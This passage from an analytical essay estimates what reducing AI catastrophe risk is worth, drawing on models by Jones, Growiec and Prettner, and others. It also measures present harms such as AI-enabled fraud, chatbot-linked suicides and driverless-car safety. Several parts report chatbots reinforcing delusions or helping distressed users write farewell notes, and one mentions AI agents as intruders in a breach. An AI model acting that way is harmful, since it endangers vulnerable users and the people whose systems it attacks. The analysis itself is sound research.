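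The same method works with forecasts from sceptics. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2050. If exactly 10% die, a life is worth $7 million and the discount rate is 3%, removing one hundredth of that risk is worth about $8.4 billion to the US, or $300 million a year from 2022 to 2050. The tournament's AI experts put the risk at 5%, which raises the value to nearly $60 billion. But the superforecasters put the risk by 2030 at only 0.01%, and removing one hundredth of that is worth about $200 million. These sums include Americans who will be born before the catastrophe, so they slightly overstate the value to people alive today.

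### How much of GDP to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates the best budget and gets far larger numbers. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year.

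The $100,000 would have to buy the removal of the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which spending removes only some of it. A typical person divides their income *y* between consumption and safety spending *x*. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

> u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u is the well-being from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, β discounts it to the present, and δ(x) is the risk of extinction after spending *x*:

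> δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The initial risk is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. The number α measures how quickly spending removes that share. Jones's baseline uses these values:

- The initial risk is 1%, and money can remove at most half of it.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The danger comes after ten years, and people spend the same share of GDP on safety in each of them.
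- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption. A 40-year-old will have used up ten of their remaining 40 years by the time the danger comes, so after discounting the figure is about 122 years of consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best budget in this baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year, or about $4.7 trillion in the US, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP.

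Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk from 0% to 2% and a removable share of that risk from 0% to 100%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Each run finds the best budget for someone who knows the true inputs, but a real government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so the 8.1% average isn't quite a recommendation. Someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely would also start with a risk well below the simulations' average of 1%.

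### When the best budget is zero

In Jones's model, spending nothing is best when the first dollar of safety spending is worth less than a dollar of consumption:

> α × φ × δ₀ × 122 < 1

In the baseline, α is 6.93 (ten years × 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2). The left side is therefore 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, or about 4.2, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1%, each dollar removes a tenth as much risk, so the left side is only 0.42 and the best budget is zero.

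Setting the left side equal to 1 gives a threshold of about 0.24%. Jones's simpler approximation replaces 6.93 with 5 and 122 with 120, which raises the threshold to 0.33%. Dividing the threshold by the probability of extinction given transformative AI gives the probability of arrival at which spending becomes worthwhile. For example, if the probability of extinction given arrival is 5%, spending is worthwhile when transformative AI has at least a 4.7% chance of arriving within the decade, or 6.7% by the approximation. These break-even probabilities assume that the money would otherwise go to ordinary consumption.

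However, Jones's 6.93 includes the effect of ten years of spending, while the condition includes the cost of only one. In slides from August 2025, Jones estimates that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75% in the baseline. With life worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.0025 × 122, or about 0.3 years of consumption. The model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing, so the spending costs more than three times what the reduction is worth. The recommended budget also costs more than its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years of consumption.

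Counting the cost of all ten years lowers the baseline figure from 4.2 to 0.42 and raises the threshold tenfold, to about 2.4%. The best budget would then be zero at Jones's baseline risk of 1%, and probably in most of his simulations.

| Chance of extinction given transformative AI | Break-even chance of arrival, Jones's condition | Break-even chance of arrival, charging for all ten years |
|---|---|---|
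| 1% | 24% | None, even if arrival is certain |
| 5% | 4.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 24% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 12% |

The table assumes that everyone dies. A catastrophe that killed 2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, would need about four times the probability to give each person the same chance of dying.

Jones's published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases it considers, even with no weight on future generations. In the slides, he called a third of 1%, or about $100 billion, "straightforward" to justify. The baseline doesn't justify that amount once the model includes the cost of every year's spending, though it may be justified under other assumptions.

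Safety spending might work much better than Jones assumes. In his baseline, $400 billion removes less than 0.5% of the risk, while Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to remove about 5% of the risk they consider. By Jones's valuation, safety work has to be about 2.4 times as effective as in his baseline to be worth funding if the risk is 1%, and 24 times as effective if the risk is 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley's package is about 12 times as effective, so equally effective AI work would be worth funding at 1% risk but not at 0.1%. The two papers use similar dollar values for a life and differ mainly on how much risk the spending would remove, which neither has measured.

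### Objections to Jones's method

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also raised effectiveness, among other points about the model, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. In a quicker calculation, Jones assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, which suggests a budget of 1.8% of GDP. Lashkari put question marks beside the 0.01 and calculated that it implied about $1,000 per person, while the full model's baseline comes to nearly $14,000. Some of that gap comes from the accounting problem, but Jones had no data for choosing between the two figures in any case.

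Lashkari also doubted that safety spending is separate from AI development. Most of the proposals he looked at for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops and slow its progress, a loss that a safety budget doesn't include. It also isn't obvious what a safety programme costing 15.8% of GDP would buy. When he was writing, US investment in AI was about 1% of GDP, and the country spent between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on preventing climate change.

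Some catastrophes on Lashkari's list, such as mass unemployment or a small group gaining most economic and political power, don't kill anyone. The value of a statistical life can't measure these harms, because the people affected are still alive. Jones's figures are therefore too low for anyone who fears permanent disempowerment as much as extinction.

Not all of Lashkari's remaining criticisms imply a smaller budget. People who dislike unknown probabilities might plan for the worst plausible one, which would increase spending. He also questioned the assumption, made when adding up statistical lives, that human extinction is the same as the death of every individual.

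Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, addresses that last question by looking at US spending on defence against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that the US spent about $3 billion and lowered the chance of losing its population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million Americans, that implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

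The asteroid budget is better evidence of what governments will pay than of what they should pay. The public might really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, but Chevalier also suggests that people find very small probabilities hard to judge, and in a 2023 survey only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA. Chevalier points out that a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else for free, so each government has a reason to wait for others to pay. An American budget that counts only American lives ignores most of the benefit, but if it counted everyone's lives, countries would need a way to share the cost.

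### The price of a safe takeover

Growiec and Prettner, whose four-part formula appeared above, imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity after AI has taken over. The planner can accept a risky AI or give up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever, in return for an AI certain to be safe. They calculate the share that would make the two choices equally good.

In one version, there is a 1% chance that the AI's goals are wrong from the outset, which kills everyone immediately. If the goals are right, there is a 1% chance that nobody can correct them later, which kills everyone after 50 years. In Growiec and Prettner's results, the planner would still pay at least 12% of consumption a year. That figure assumes a 5% discount rate and an economy growing at 5% a year. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, it rises to 25%.

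These figures are for a world in which transformative AI has already arrived and taken over. Anyone deciding today has to allow for the chance that neither will happen. In this part of the paper Growiec and Prettner assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and on that assumption the adjustment is simple:

> Share to pay today = 1 − (1 − share to pay at takeover)^P

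P is the probability that transformative AI arrives and takes over. In Growiec and Prettner's low estimate, described earlier, P is 2% (0.2 × 0.1). At that probability, the payment of 12% falls to 0.26%, and the payment of 25% falls to 0.57%. If the takeover is ten years away, discounting lowers them further, to 0.16% and 0.42%.

That is a large reduction, but the result is still far more than people were spending. In 2023, 0.16% of American consumption was about $30 billion. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The two sums aren't directly comparable, though, because the planner's payment removes the entire risk, while $30 billion of real research might not.

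The planner also values life very highly. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that a year of life is worth about 11 times what a person consumes in a year. Jones's $10 million, spread over the 40 years an average American has left, comes to about 4.5 times annual consumption. Using Jones's ratio would cut the lowest payment at takeover from 12% to about 6%. The planner also counts people born long after the takeover, though with less weight on later years, so the result isn't strictly limited to people alive today.

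### The cost of a year of life

An individual donor needs to know what a gift would achieve. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a rough estimate for someone who sees little or no value in creating new happy people. If all 7.6 billion people then alive had died, they would have lost about 32.5 years of life each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes, spread evenly over the century, and supposed that spending $1 billion in a given year would remove 1% of that year's risk.

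The average cost was $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. Lewis concluded that this was worse value than the best work in global health but better value than much healthcare spending in rich countries.

The figure of $9,200 per year of life may be too high for an expected-value comparison. Lewis also reported that the $1 billion would save about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or roughly $3,000 per year. The $9,200 figure is an average of many possible costs per year, and it is presumably higher because cases in which the money achieves very little raise the average a lot. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible should instead divide the total cost by the expected number of years saved.

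The timing of the risk also matters more when only living people count. Lewis points out that the same reduction in risk is worth less ten years later, because some people alive today will have died and those born since don't count. He assumed the risk was spread evenly over time, but thought it was probably lower now and higher later, which would make the benefit to people alive today smaller than he estimated. But one commenter thought that work against extinction would also prevent smaller disasters, and that this might be worth more to living people than preventing extinction itself.

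Another commenter on the essay did the calculation for AI alone and got a far lower cost per life. They assumed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that an extra $1 billion of safety research would remove 1% of that risk. With 8 billion people alive, the cost is $125 per life. Lewis's $1 billion also removes 1% of a risk, but that risk is for a single year and is only 0.01%, a thousand times smaller.

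Someone who doubts that transformative AI is near can change the probability and keep the commenter's other assumptions. If the risk that AI kills everyone is 0.5%, saving a life by reducing that risk costs $2,500. That is slightly less than the $3,000 to $7,000 or more that the commenter gave for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. If the risk is 0.05%, the cost rises to $25,000 per life, and mosquito nets save more lives for the same money.

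## How much harm present AI systems do and what it costs to prevent

Present-day harm needs no forecast, but it is still hard to measure, because much of the harm that involves AI would have happened without it:

> Harm caused by AI = harm that happened − harm that would have happened anyway

Crime reports, lawsuits and news stories record only the harm that happened, and usually only where somebody noticed the AI.

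### Fraud and cyberattacks

The most detailed figures are for fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 internet crime complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the year's total of nearly $21 billion. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Criminals use AI to hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once, or to make videos in which a celebrity seems to recommend an investment.

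The FBI calls a complaint "AI related" if it contains any reference to AI. That would include a complaint from someone who lost money on a fictitious AI company, even if the criminals wrote every message themselves, but not one from someone who never realised that the voice on the phone was synthetic.

Most victims don't complain to the FBI. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults for *United States of Scams* (2026), and about 6% said they had personally lost money to a scammer in 2025. Gallup multiplied that share by the adult population and by the average loss of $4,371 to get a total of $68 billion. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few very large losses strongly affect the average. Respondents thought that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. If the average loss from those scams was the same as from the rest, victims lost about $8 billion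 to them.

Other estimates of the total vary widely. A second survey gave about $37 billion, according to American Banker. The research company Javelin put scam losses at $10.7 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing*. That was a fall of 45% in a year when losses reported to the FBI rose by 26%. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) scaled up the FBI's figures to allow for unreported crime. It estimated losses of $148 billion in all and $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

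Both of the federation's figures are about seven times what victims reported. A single multiplier is doubtful because people report large losses more often than small ones. Gallup found that victims reported to federal authorities about 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more, but only 3% of those that cost less than $125. Reports therefore cover a larger share of the money lost than of the victims, so a multiplier based on the number of victims would exaggerate the total loss.

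So AI was involved in at least several hundred million dollars of fraud in the US in 2025, and perhaps $6 billion to $8 billion. These estimates don't show how much of that fraud AI caused. Investment and romance scams are older than chatbots, and the FBI points out that people have manipulated audio and video for decades. If victims would have kept a quarter of the $8 billion without AI, then AI caused $2 billion of harm, but I made up that fraction for illustration.

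The figures for AI-assisted cyberattacks are much smaller and much less reliable. Across data breaches, malware, ransomware, hijacked phone numbers and networks of infected computers, 144 complaints to the FBI mention AI, with losses of about $6.3 million. Sixteen of these are ransomware complaints with a recorded loss of zero, but the FBI normally leaves lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work out of its ransomware figures, and some victims give no figure. A company can also recover from an attack without ever learning whether the attacker used AI. AI's role in the Hugging Face breach is unusually clear because the intruders were AI agents.

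### Chatbots and driverless cars

The clearest count of deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) describes at least 10 lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025. The cases involve six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten people died by suicide. Later suits over ChatGPT concern a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

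The companies dispute that their products caused the harm. In the best-known case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI replied that he had shown risk factors long before he began using ChatGPT, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, most often by reinforcing delusions, and 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so these counts do not show how common either effect is, and the researchers said they had not documented a causal link. The Virginia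 Division of Legislative Services (2026) likewise found little scientific evidence of a causal effect across the population.

Such an effect would be hard to see. By the World Health Organization's figures, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million users in late 2025, so about 70,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect on anyone. If it raised the rate by 1%, it would cause about 700 deaths a year, only a few of which would appear in the lawsuits. Lowering the rate by 1% would prevent as many deaths, but no lawsuit would reveal that. Dupré's *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade* calculates from OpenAI's own figures that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A small change in how the chatbot answers them could do a great deal of good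 or harm.

Driverless cars are easier to assess because they can be compared with human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days.

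Waymo has an interest in the result, which also depends on whether the human benchmark is fair. But the cars would have been far safer than the benchmark even with three times as many serious crashes. On these figures, the harm from Waymo's cars is negative in the formula above, even though people have been hurt in crashes involving them.

### What incident databases can show

Incident databases collect reports of AI harm, often from the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one that includes the Danish study. The reason given in the entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), is that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and even suicides, but the researchers had made no such causal claim. Counting the entry as a confirmed case of harm therefore relies on the database's label, which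 the study doesn't support.

A count of entries in the OECD's database could also include the same death twice. The database has an entry from November 2025 titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* and one from January 2026 titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth*. Both draw on several reports about young Americans.

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, screened 214 news articles and kept 71 that described a specific psychiatric crisis after chatbot use. Those 71 articles covered only 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 reported a suicide and only one cited police or medical documents. Journalists have good reason to report deaths before milder harms, so the share of suicides in these articles doesn't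 show that most chatbot harms are fatal. Readers also can't calculate a rate of harm, because the articles don't include the number of people who used a chatbot without a crisis.

Compulsory reporting reduces the selection problem but leaves other problems. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and it no longer asks several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. Espeland (2026), who works at NHTSA, counted 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which automated driving was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. She drew no conclusion about safety, which would also require the miles driven and a human benchmark, as in Waymo's comparison.

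Even compulsory reports can miss crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) warned the regulator that some could go unreported simply because of how a manufacturer accesses its vehicles' data. The problem is worse for partial automation, in which a human driver must still supervise the car. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* complains that inconsistent recording makes the regulator's database less useful for those systems. (The NTSB is the federal agency that investigates crashes.)

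Databases are useful for showing that a harm can happen and how it comes about, and for deciding what to study properly. They are poor evidence of a trend, because more entries may reflect more harm, more users or more attention. The leader of the Danish study thought that part of the increase in the records came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

He also thought the cases in those records were only a small part of the total, and there is good reason to think present-day harms are larger than any count of them. Only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey were reported to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement, and victims may not know that AI was involved. The psychiatrists writing in Psychiatric Times (2025) knew of no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. Most importantly, a small effect on hundreds of millions of people can add up to large harm without producing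 a single case that anyone could confidently blame on AI. These points justify a wide range of estimates and better measurement, but not any particular higher number.

### Putting unlike harms on one scale

Some harms barely appear in financial figures. The FBI has no separate category for sexual deepfakes, but 214 of the complaints that mention AI concern the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. Recorded losses from these complaints total $9,866, an average of $46 each. In sextortion, someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. Across all sextortion cases, whether or not AI made the images, victims under 20 lost an average of $115 and victims aged 60 or over lost $2,433, so a ranking by financial loss would count a case in the older group 21 times as much as one in the younger group.

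Wrongful decisions by software raise a similar problem. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to detect benefit fraud. After a review, the agency concluded that 85% of the 40,195 accusations the software had made on its own were wrong. The software was much simpler than current AI, but people fear the same kind of harm from automated decisions today. Repaying the money doesn't make up for months without income or for being treated as a criminal.

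An analyst can compare such harms with deaths by converting both to money. The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $11.8 million. At that value, the $893 million of AI-related losses reported to the FBI is equivalent to about 76 deaths, and the rougher estimate of $8 billion to about 680.

This treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. The median scam in Gallup's survey cost $500, and about a third of American adults couldn't use savings to cover an unexpected expense larger than that. Among households earning less than $80,000 a year, 58% of victims called the scam a moderate or severe hardship. Unlike a death, fraud also moves money from one person to another instead of destroying something, so an economist adding up everyone's gains and losses might count the criminal's gain, though few people would want to.

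The second method converts harms to lost years of healthy life, a measure that can include distress. In the Gallup survey, 73% of people in affected households said that the scam had damaged their mental health or wellbeing. About 15 million Americans lost money to scammers, and if 12% of the scams involved AI, about 1.8 million people were victims of AI scams. If each lost the equivalent of 1% of a healthy year, the total is 18,000 years, or about 450 deaths at 40 years per death. At 0.1%, the total is 45 deaths. Nobody measured either percentage, so the result is mostly a judgment about how bad it is to be scammed.

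Both methods leave out effects on trust. One woman told Gallup that after falling for a fraudulent advertisement, she was afraid to buy her daughter's birthday present from another site. Javelin found that many bank customers now hesitate to respond to genuine fraud warnings.

A donor can also refuse to compare some harms by expected value. Many people think a government must not falsely accuse its citizens of fraud, even if the system that produces the accusations saves enough money to prevent deaths elsewhere. On that view, fair treatment is a limit on what anyone may do, whatever the benefits. The donor could then set aside part of the budget to protect fair treatment and rank only the remaining harms by expected value, but the calculation can't determine how much to set aside.

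### What remedies achieve for the money

For fraud, the FBI has published an estimate of the harm averted but not of the cost of averting it. Its Operation Level Up finds people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. According to *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*, the operation has warned more than 8,000 victims and has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. That is about $60,000 per person, although the figure depends on a guess about how much more each victim would have paid.

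If the operation cost $50 million (an invented figure), it spent ten cents per dollar of loss averted. About 6% of the cryptocurrency losses reported to the FBI involve complaints that mention AI. If the same share of the averted losses involved AI, the operation averted $29 million of AI-related losses, at $1.72 per dollar. The operation therefore looks like good value for preventing fraud in general, but poor value if only AI-enabled fraud counts. A donor who wants to help people should use the ten-cent figure, because fraud hurts victims just as much when a human wrote the messages.

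The best evidence that chatbots have improved comes from more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by the nonprofit Transluce. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

The models' behavior has improved, but a donor can't tell from that how many deaths the changes prevented or what they cost. At $11.8 million per life, $100 million of such work would be worthwhile if it prevented nine deaths. Nobody could detect a difference of nine deaths among 70,000, so the donor would have to judge the work by simulations like Transluce's.

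Michigan's review gives a rough idea of the value of human checks. Of the 22,589 accusations in which staff had some involvement, 44% were wrong, compared with 85% of those the software made alone. If staff were responsible for the whole difference and their time cost $50 per case (an invented figure), preventing one false accusation would have cost about $122. But the agency didn't assign cases at random, so staff may simply have handled easier ones. The 44% error rate also suggests that adding a person isn't enough by itself.

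The benefits of AI belong in this calculation when a remedy would remove them. Taking Waymo's cars off the road would have prevented about three serious crashes and, by the company's comparison, caused about 58, so an assessment of a ban should include both. A chatbot that responds better to suicidal users can still help everyone else with their homework, so a donor paying for that improvement has few lost benefits to count. A programme that warns fraud victims doesn't interfere with banks' use of AI to detect fraud, so the money banks save that way doesn't affect whether the warnings are worth their cost.

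## How tractability is estimated

The share of AI catastrophe risk that a dollar removes is the least measured quantity in the calculation. When the FBI warns someone about a cryptocurrency scam, it can check whether the payments stop, but nobody can make a similar check on work meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, and a world in which the work succeeded might look just like one that was never in danger.

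NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that a proper trial of safety funding would need several copies of the world, some with the funding and some without. Smaller trials are possible. For example, a fellowship could compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, to see which group later did more safety research. This would not show how much the research lowers the risk, so someone would still have to guess that.

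### Asking people for a price

The most direct method is to ask people what they would pay to remove a fixed amount of risk, usually one basis point (0.01 percentage points). In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), Linchuan Zhang put the question to the effective altruism movement ("EA"), whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and work. Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point of existential risk, leaned towards $300 million if the work was urgent, leaned against $1 billion, and opposed anything far above $10 billion.

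Zhang based these figures mostly on one project, which he declined to name. People had gone from not wanting to fund it to wanting to fund it without much new evidence, and he worked backwards from this to a price. He then raised the price twice, once because he might be biased in the project's favor and once because he expected more funding to arrive. A friend of his got similar but slightly lower prices by dividing all the movement's money by the remaining risk, with a discount for later dollars.

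In 2022 Zhang warned that the numbers were off the cuff and probably too low, and that other people might rely on them too heavily, as some already had. NunoSempere mentions a private set of estimates by Thomas Kwa that works backwards from Zhang's. Rethink Priorities, a research group, cited Eli Lifland's estimate that saving a present life this way costs $125 to $1,250. With 8 billion people alive, a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point gives exactly that range. These estimates are probably not independent.

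Vasco Grilo collected six answers, including one of Zhang's, that ran from $100 million to $20 billion per basis point. The median was a reduction of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar:

> 0.0001 ÷ (2.17 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ $460 million per basis point

> 1 ÷ (2.17 × 10⁻¹³ × 8 billion people) ≈ $580 per present life

The second line assumes that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone. Such a catastrophe need not kill anyone, so the true cost per life is higher. The six answers also concern existential risk in general, and the $20 billion answer came from thinking about pandemics.

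Anyone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely has to adjust these prices further, because a basis point is a larger share of a small risk than of a large one. Suppose the prices were based on Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI. Spending $460 million then removes a thousandth of the risk. If the risk is really 0.5% and the money still removes a thousandth of it, the cost per life is 20 times higher, or about $11,500.

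The value of removing a basis point of risk can also be far higher than the price a donor should pay for it. NunoSempere once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him in mental health and productivity, but he could buy excellent ones for under $500. Similarly, removing a basis point might be worth $20 billion by comparison with global development work, but a donor should refuse to pay that much if someone else can do it for $460 million. He suspects that people have often confused value with price and overvalued projects as a result.

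### Starting from the whole field

Few people have an intuition for how much one researcher lowers the risk of extinction, so NunoSempere found it easier to guess what the whole AI safety community had achieved and then divide. He wrote the essay a few years before posting it, so its headcounts are old. He assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had each worked for three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and had together reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. Taking round numbers within those ranges, 1,500 people working for five years at $100,000 a year would cost $750 million. If they reduced the risk by 0.2 percentage points, each basis point would cost $37.5 million.

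His full range was $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, and the choice of average makes an even bigger difference. The median cost was $27 million, but the mean was $94 billion because it includes cases in which the community achieved almost nothing for its money. On average, $1 million removed 0.136 basis points of risk, or one basis point per $7.4 million. A donor who wants to remove as much risk as possible should use the $7.4 million figure, for the reason given earlier about Lewis's cost per year of life.

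That figure looks too good, though. It equals 136 basis points of risk removed per $1 billion, and Rethink Priorities, after reviewing earlier estimates, placed 50 to 150 basis points per $1 billion outside even the more optimistic projections. SoGive, which commissioned NunoSempere's essay, suspected that the community was smaller and had removed more risk than he assumed, which would make the work more cost-effective, but also that each person cost more, which would make it less so.

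*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, an essay from April 2026, uses the same approach to estimate the value of a researcher's time. The low case assumes that 8.3 billion people have 40 years left each, so if extinction came in 30 years, they would lose ten years each, or 83 billion years of life in total. It also assumes that ten thousand researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%. The expected gain is about 40 years of life per year of work, or roughly one life.

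In the middle case, extinction happens in ten years and eliminates about 500 billion years of life, including those of some people not yet born. A field of 2,500 researchers has a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5% in five years. Each researcher then saves a million years of life per year, or one life every five minutes.

Neither the middle case nor the low case includes a probability of extinction. Multiplying all the years at stake by 5% is correct if the researchers remove five percentage points of risk, or if everyone would otherwise certainly die. For someone who puts the risk at 0.5%, a 5% cut removes only 0.025 percentage points, and both results shrink 200-fold. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, the cost per life saved becomes $1,200 in the middle case and $30 million in the low case. The middle case is then more cost-effective than mosquito nets, while the low case is less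 cost-effective than almost anything a government would fund.

A reader of the essay asked whether most safety researchers actually work on product safety, which may do little to reduce extinction risk. The author replied that anyone who thought only 200 people were doing useful work could adjust the figures. But if the field's total effect stays the same, that adjustment helps only a donor who can identify those 200, because funding a researcher chosen at random has the same average effect as before.

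Estimates from other work can also be expressed as a cost per basis point of risk removed. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package removes ten basis points, which averages $40 billion per basis point. The $1 billion in Lewis removes 0.01 basis points, which is equivalent to $100 billion per basis point. A commenter on *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* gave a far lower figure and thought that work to slow AI down could easily achieve a basis point for $1 million.

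| Estimate | What the money pays for | Cost per basis point | Cost per present life if everyone would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter on *Thresholds 1* | Slowing AI | $1 million | $1.25 |
| NunoSempere, from mean risk removed | The average safety researcher | $7.4 million | $9 |
| Zhang | Projects from clearly worth funding to doubtful | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 |
| Median of Grilo's six | Projects just worth funding | $460 million | $580 |
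| Open Philanthropy's cautious bar | Projects that beat global development | $20 billion | $25,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley | Mostly pandemic measures | $40 billion | $50,000 |
| Lewis | Work against extinction from any cause | $100 billion | $125,000 |

Jones's baseline, at more than $800 billion per basis point, is higher than any figure in the table. Part of the spread comes from different estimates of the total risk. Lewis assumed 1% over a century, while NunoSempere put it at 7% to 30% in another of his calculations. The rest comes from disagreement about how much safety work can reduce that risk, which the forecasts of catastrophe in the earlier section can't settle.

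### Returns to each doubling

Dividing a field's achievements by its headcount gives the average researcher's effect. A donor needs the effect of the next one, which is usually smaller because returns diminish. The common assumption is that each doubling of effort removes the same share of the risk:

> Share of the risk removed = k × log₂(new effort ÷ old effort)

Here k is the share removed per doubling. Suppose a field spends $200 million a year and k is 1%. Raising spending to $400 million removes 1% of the risk, and removing about another 1% takes a further $400 million a year. The next dollar removes:

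> k ÷ (0.693 × current spending)

When annual spending is $200 million, an extra $1 million removes about 0.0072% of the risk. If there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 2 billion people, the extra $1 million saves about 720 lives in expectation, at about $1,400 each.

Under this formula, the average effect per person can be much larger than the effect of the next person to join. A field that grows from 10 people to 1,280 has doubled seven times. If each doubling removes 1% of the risk, the field has removed 7%, or 0.0055% per person, but the next person removes only 0.0011%. On these numbers, the April 2026 essay's value for a year of research would be about five times too high for someone joining now.

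Returns may not fall this smoothly. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* doubted that the first $1 billion is always the best spent, because AI safety has no settled methods yet and may have offered few easy gains early on. The commenter also thought it unclear whether past work, apart from recruiting and training people, had done more good than harm. Some problems may need a large team before anyone makes progress, in which case the fiftieth researcher adds more than the fifth. The logarithmic formula also doesn't determine the size of k, which someone still has to guess.

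The size of the field is easier to estimate, though only roughly. The April 2026 essay gives 1,000 to 2,000 researchers, a figure its author heard in several separate conversations. According to NunoSempere, 80,000 Hours estimated 100 to 800 full-time workers in 2022. If the middle of each range is right and both counts cover the same kind of work, the field has more than tripled since 2022. Under logarithmic returns, the next researcher would then achieve about 30% of what one would have achieved at that time.

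At NunoSempere's estimate of $70,000 to $150,000 per person, salaries for 1,000 to 2,000 researchers total $70 million to $300 million a year. Actual spending is probably higher, since this leaves out computing and SoGive thought the estimate per person was too low. Spending is still small compared with the $40 billion a year that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects from AI wealth. If 1% of that went to safety research, it would add $400 million a year, more than doubling the salary total.

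When AI does research, the next dollar spent on safety can remove less risk than before, even though the field as a whole removes more. Suppose a researcher costs $150,000 a year, and another $50,000 of AI lets that person do two thirds more. The researcher's former yearly output now costs $120,000. But if everyone in the field uses AI in the same way, the total amount of research also rises by two thirds, so each further unit of research removes 40% less risk. Together, the two changes mean that the next dollar removes 25% less risk.

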